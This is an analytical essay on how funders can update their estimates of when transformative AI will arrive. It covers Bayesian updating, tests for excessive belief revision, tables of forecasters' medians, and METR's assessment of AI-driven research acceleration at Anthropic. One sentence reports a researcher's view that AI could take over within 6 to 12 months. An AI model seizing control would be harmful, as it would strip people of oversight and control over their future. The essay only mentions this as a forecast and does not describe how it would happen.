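Suppose a funder starts with even odds on early and late arrival. An AI system then passes a test that it would be three times as likely to pass if AI were coming early as if it were coming late. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the funder multiplies the odds by three, the likelihood ratio. The odds go from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, so the probability of early arrival rises from 50 to 75 percent. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise it to 90 percent.

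Failing the test is also evidence. In the foundation's rule for releasing a reserve, the chance of a pass is 90 percent if AI is coming early and 30 percent if it is coming late, so a failure lowers the belief in early arrival from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. Before the test, there is a 60 percent chance that the funder's belief will rise by 25 points and a 40 percent chance that it will fall by 37.5 points. The belief is more likely to rise than to fall, but the average change is zero, which makes the belief a martingale. If the average change were positive, the funder would already have a reason to hold a higher belief.

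Forecasters can expect their median arrival date to move even though they should expect no change, on average, in their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40 percent chance of arriving in 2050, so the median is 2030. Next year's evidence is equally likely to raise the chance of 2030 to 80 percent or lower it to 40 percent, so the average is still 60 percent. But the median stays at 2030 in the first case and moves to 2050 in the second, so the forecaster expects it to move ten years later on average. This expectation doesn't show that the forecaster has made a mistake, but someone who is certain that their median will move earlier, whatever the evidence, should move it today.

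### How to tell whether a forecaster revises too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) uses the martingale property to test whether a forecaster updates correctly. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 percent and zero when the forecaster is sure. If the forecaster updates correctly, total movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. For example, a change from 50 to 75 percent adds 0.0625 of movement and lowers uncertainty by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.1875. A forecaster who keeps swinging between 40 and 70 percent accumulates movement without becoming more certain.

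A single series of forecasts rarely fails the test. For someone who starts at 50 percent, movement must reach the proven cutoff of 2.69 before we can reject correct updating with 95 percent confidence. That would take more than forty swings of 25 points. The test works much better on many forecasts at once. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts that over three thousand people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20 percent more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices in a large sports betting market came close to passing.

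*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) combined an experiment with data from betting and financial markets, and found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A funder who follows AI news every week sees a lot of weak evidence, and so may overreact to it.

There is no way to test whether a forecaster revised too much if they report only an expected value, such as an average date. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from someone who is updating correctly. Most public forecasts of AI arrival are medians, so they can't be used to judge whether the forecasters revised too much.

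### The price of a weak signal

In the three-period example, a signal that is right 75 percent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves the planner's belief in early arrival to 75 or 25 percent. The money m left after period 1 is then worth 1.031√m or 1.25√m, which averages 1.140√m. The planner should spend 43.5 percent of the budget in period 1. The expected payoff is 1.517, which is 1.1 percent more than the best fixed schedule achieves.

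| Accuracy of the signal | Change in belief | Gain over the best fixed schedule | Most the planner should pay, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 25 points | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 40 points | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 50 points | 4.5% | 8.4% |

A 75 percent signal moves the belief half as far as a perfect one but is worth only about a quarter as much, because the gain grows with the square of the change. (The last column is about twice the gain because the payoff in this example grows with the square root of the budget.)

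Overreacting to a signal can wipe out its benefit. If the planner treats a signal that is right 60 percent of the time as though it were right 75 percent of the time, the payoff falls 0.2 percent below that of the best fixed schedule, which ignores the signal.

A weak signal can still justify a good deal of preparation. Under the strict ramp-up limit, a 75 percent signal raises the best first-period spending from 44.4 to 48 percent, about two thirds of the way to the 50 percent that is best with a perfect signal. The gain is 1.0 percent, about half of which comes from preparing.

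### How the forecasts have changed

Over five years, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five. Five years of that fall came from the passage of time, so the expected arrival date moved about forty years earlier.

AI researchers' timelines also shortened, by about 30 percent between surveys in 2022 and 2023. Ord's Forethought essay describes the two surveys, which asked researchers from the top AI conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

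Individual forecasters have left more detailed records. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group calls this milestone TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
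|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The April 2026 figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. Some older entries are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, is a guess at the median implied by the 30 percent chance he had given to human-level AI by 2040.

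The reasons for the changes vary. Lifland moved his forecast earlier in 2022 because he had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and general knowledge tests. In 2025 he moved it later, partly because the group had corrected errors in its own forecasting model. A funder following his forecasts that year would have seen a change that partly reflected those corrections as well as news about AI.

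Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI and one of the best-known advocates of longer timelines, gave a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord notes that Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts converged between 2023 and early 2026, as Erdil's moved earlier and Kokotajlo's moved later.

Forecasts of AI arrival probably moved earlier in late 2026. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish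 of them, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

Other forecasts from that month range widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too quickly. Ord's July median for transformative AI is much later, at 2038.

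### Whether the forecasts became more certain

The medians moved a long way, but the distributions stayed wide. In the leading forecasts that Epoch AI summarised in 2023, every 80 percent interval was at least 50 years wide. In the researcher surveys, the intervals ran from years to centuries. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's 80 percent interval began in 2027 and ended after 2050, even though his median was about four years away.

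At the start of 2026, someone asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecast less uncertain. The answer, in a discussion on its blog, was that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that uncertainty could easily go up, especially if arrival seemed to be moving later. The remaining probability would then spread over more years.

In August the AI Futures Project became slightly more confident. Three ways of predicting when AI could replace a company's software engineers, based on task length, coding speed and revenue, had given similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The group acknowledged, however, that its members might have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. The agreement turned out to be weak evidence that the model was right, because within three months METR's figures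 implied a speed-up from AI that even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance.

Uncertainty rose on at least one fixed question. According to a reader's comment on an AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo had lowered his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 from 25 to 23 percent. If his figure is now in the group's range of 35 to 65 percent, his uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), has risen from 0.18 to at least 0.23. This doesn't mean he updated badly, since a single update can raise uncertainty, and the movement is far too small to fail Augenblick and Rabin's test.

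The same figures give a rough measure of how strong the autumn's evidence was. Moving from 23 to 35 percent takes a likelihood ratio of 1.8, and moving from 23 to 65 percent takes 6.2. Lifland and his colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on them. So for people who took it very seriously, one of the most important pieces of evidence in years was about as strong as the 75 percent signal in the three-period example.

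### Whether anyone could have predicted the revisions

A long run of revisions in one direction looks like a mistake that forecasters could have corrected sooner. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies expected it to be slightly faster than it was, and anyone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take 6 to 18 months would have done well.

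Some forecasts soon looked wrong. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes at Planned Obsolescence, predicted how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year. By early March, her forecast already looked too conservative.

However, these misses are not independent. If progress sped up unexpectedly in 2026, that one surprise would have made hundreds of forecasts too slow at once. Todd's results suggest that forecasters were too cautious, but they don't show that anyone could have known it in 2025. Kokotajlo's median in the table also reversed direction, moving earlier until 2022, later from 2025 until January 2026, and then earlier again. A funder who had extrapolated the trend at the end of 2022 would have been wrong for the next three years.

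November's revisions are easier to criticise. Mowshowitz thinks many people were only making up for earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster progress for months. He asks what these people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. If they expected roughly what it found, the report shouldn't have changed their forecasts much. Tadepalli calls the reactions suspiciously asymmetric. If finding a speed-up shortens a consistent forecaster's timelines, finding none would have lengthened them.

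Mowshowitz thinks people updated too late and Tadepalli thinks they updated too much, and both could be partly right. Augenblick and his colleagues' finding suggests that people would overreact to each new model and underreact to a year of steadily faster progress. A foundation could protect itself by recording its probabilities for a few fixed questions, such as TED-AI by the end of 2028, and checking them for excess movement once it had enough.

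### Longer tasks

One of the most closely watched signals is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks and estimates in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that the horizon was growing tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months.

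The trend comes out regularly and costs a funder nothing, so it meets most of the requirements for a useful signal. But nobody knows which length of task matters. Early in 2026, Lifland estimated that an AI would need a horizon of about 125 years of human work before it could replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put it at three years, then cut that to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

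The choice of tasks matters just as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of 4. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 20 is about 17 months of progress. The foundation's rule releases its reserve when AI can complete half of a set of month-long projects, so it might release the money more than a year earlier if those projects are easy to check than if they are messier.

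### AI that speeds up AI research

Direct evidence that AI is automating AI research should be more informative about arrival, because many forecasters expect that automation to bring about arrival. Until late 2026, most of this evidence came from asking people. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

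METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and his colleagues used.

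Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings when they came out but later became less comfortable with that position. He argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments at the same time, since better researchers can make use of more. The added computing power, rather than AI, would then explain part of the acceleration. He also distrusts the polls in which staff reported speed-ups of up to 12 times. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was about 40 percent of headcount, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

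His most important objection for a funder is that faster AI research may not lead quickly to AI that dominates every field. People who expect a late arrival often think a shortage of data from outside AI research will hold AI up, and METR's report doesn't address that. Suppose news raises a funder's estimate of the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by 2028 from 20 to 60 percent. If the funder sees a 50 percent chance that such a system would soon lead to arrival, its belief in early arrival rises from 10 to 30 percent. That is half as far as the belief would move if such a system were certain to lead to arrival soon, so the news is worth about a quarter as much.

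### What AI companies disclose

AI companies see evidence about their own progress before outsiders, who may get it late or incomplete. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

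The public statement was consistent with the private one, but a funder watching for a factor of 2 would not have learned until November how close the company had been in August. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. Outside reviewers can still improve the signal by pointing out when a company's reasoning is weak. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the same risk didn't adequately support its conclusion.

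Predictions from company leaders are another kind of disclosure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent. Todd's scoring suggests that funders should take such predictions seriously but add several months to a year to short-range ones.

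How much notice this evidence gives depends on whose forecast of arrival is right. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, METR's report gave 2 to 14 months' warning. In the earlier example, it took ten months for a foundation to approve payments and its grantees to hire people. If a foundation had started when METR's report came out, its grantees' new staff would be at work in September 2027. If Ord's median is right, those staff would have more than a decade to work before arrival.

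### Milestones that nobody can date

Many disagreements about AI arrival dates are partly about what the date refers to. Mowshowitz lists six possible meanings of a timeline, from the first AI system with some particular ability to the point when everyone is dead. The point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, falls between these two.

Kokotajlo's 2020 forecast was for the point of no return, while his November 2023 forecast was for the automation of 99 percent of remote jobs. Part of the movement in the table may therefore come from changes in what he was forecasting.

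Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from below but can't tell exactly when they have entered it. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that existing AI already counted as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but agrees that this is now debatable. A forecast of when AI will reach a vague milestone becomes less useful as the milestone gets closer, which is when funders most need the forecast.

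A funder's deadline is the milestone after which its own work can no longer make a difference. A group that lobbies for regulation might lose its influence at the point of no return. A group that makes AI systems safer to use in research may run out of time sooner, when a company starts relying on a superhuman AI researcher. Their deadlines could be a year or more apart even if the two groups agree on every forecast.

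### What following the forecasts would have changed

Suppose a funder in July 2022 had based its spending on the medium-difficulty results of Cook and Corlouer's model. It would have spent about 30 percent of its capital a year if the median arrival date was 8 years away, 12 percent if it was 18 years away and 10 percent if it was 28 years away.

A funder that trusted Lifland would have started by spending 10 percent of its money a year. Interpolating between the model's results gives a rate of about 18 percent in January 2024, 30 percent by that December, about 27 percent in November 2025 and around 30 percent again the following April. Not counting investment growth, the funder would have about 34 percent of its money left at the end of 2026, compared with 62 percent if it had ignored the news and stayed at 10 percent.

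So the news would have made a large difference, but most of it came from one gradual change between 2022 and the end of 2024. Reviewing the forecast each January would have left the funder with 35 percent of its money instead of 34. The reversals of 2025, which made headlines, would hardly have affected its spending.

The choice of forecaster mattered too. Since November 2020, Kokotajlo's median arrival date has always been less than ten years away. A funder that trusted him would have spent about 30 percent a year and would now have a fifth of its money left. In January 2024 his median and Lifland's were eleven years apart, which is more than either median moved in the following two years. A funder that averaged their distributions would have spent faster in 2022 than one that followed Lifland, and would have had less to correct later.

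Nobody can yet say which of these funders did best, because TED-AI hasn't arrived. The fastest one might also have struggled to spend so much well in 2022, when the field had too few grantmakers and large projects. But if TED-AI arrives in 2027, the funder that ignored the news will probably have held more than half its money for too long.

### Whether better forecasts are worth paying for

In the three-period example, a planner with no other evidence should pay up to 2.2 percent of the budget for a signal that is 75 percent accurate, or 22 million dollars for a funder with a billion. But funders already get a lot of evidence free, so they should judge a new study by what it adds. For the same funder, raising a signal's accuracy from 50 to 55 percent is worth about 0.9 million dollars, while raising it from 75 to 80 percent is worth about 10 million. Extra accuracy is worth more to a planner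 who already knows a lot, because one who knows only a little would hardly change the plan.

Good evidence can be cheap to produce compared with these sums. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, and its results reached every funder at once. But money alone wouldn't have been enough, because METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the data. A funder who wants better forecasts may therefore do more good by helping independent evaluators get access to other companies than by paying for another model of the public evidence.

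Ordinary forecasting has also become much cheaper. A team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear whether they do as well on the conditional questions a funder most needs answered, such as how likely TED-AI is within a year if AI passes a certain research test.

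Some advocates of a pause in AI development think that enough is already known and that the risk has been too high and too close for years. They also think that a good project should work on many possible timelines, and that a plan is probably too fragile if a small change in the forecast overturns it. They have seen people abandon promising work that would produce results in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and find only something worse.

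This argument is strong for anyone who would do the same thing whatever the forecast. A campaigner for a pause gains little from learning that the median forecast for arrival is 2029 instead of 2033. The difference is more useful to a foundation deciding between three-year fellowships and six-month grants, although the 2022–2026 record suggests that the foundation needs a new forecast about once a year, not after every product launch.

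The argument also leaves out people who haven't made up their minds. Many officials have not spent years reading about AI and don't share the campaigners' view of the danger. Forecasts backed by data have already helped persuade some people in government to take AGI seriously. A funder might reasonably pay for such forecasts even if they never changed its own budget.
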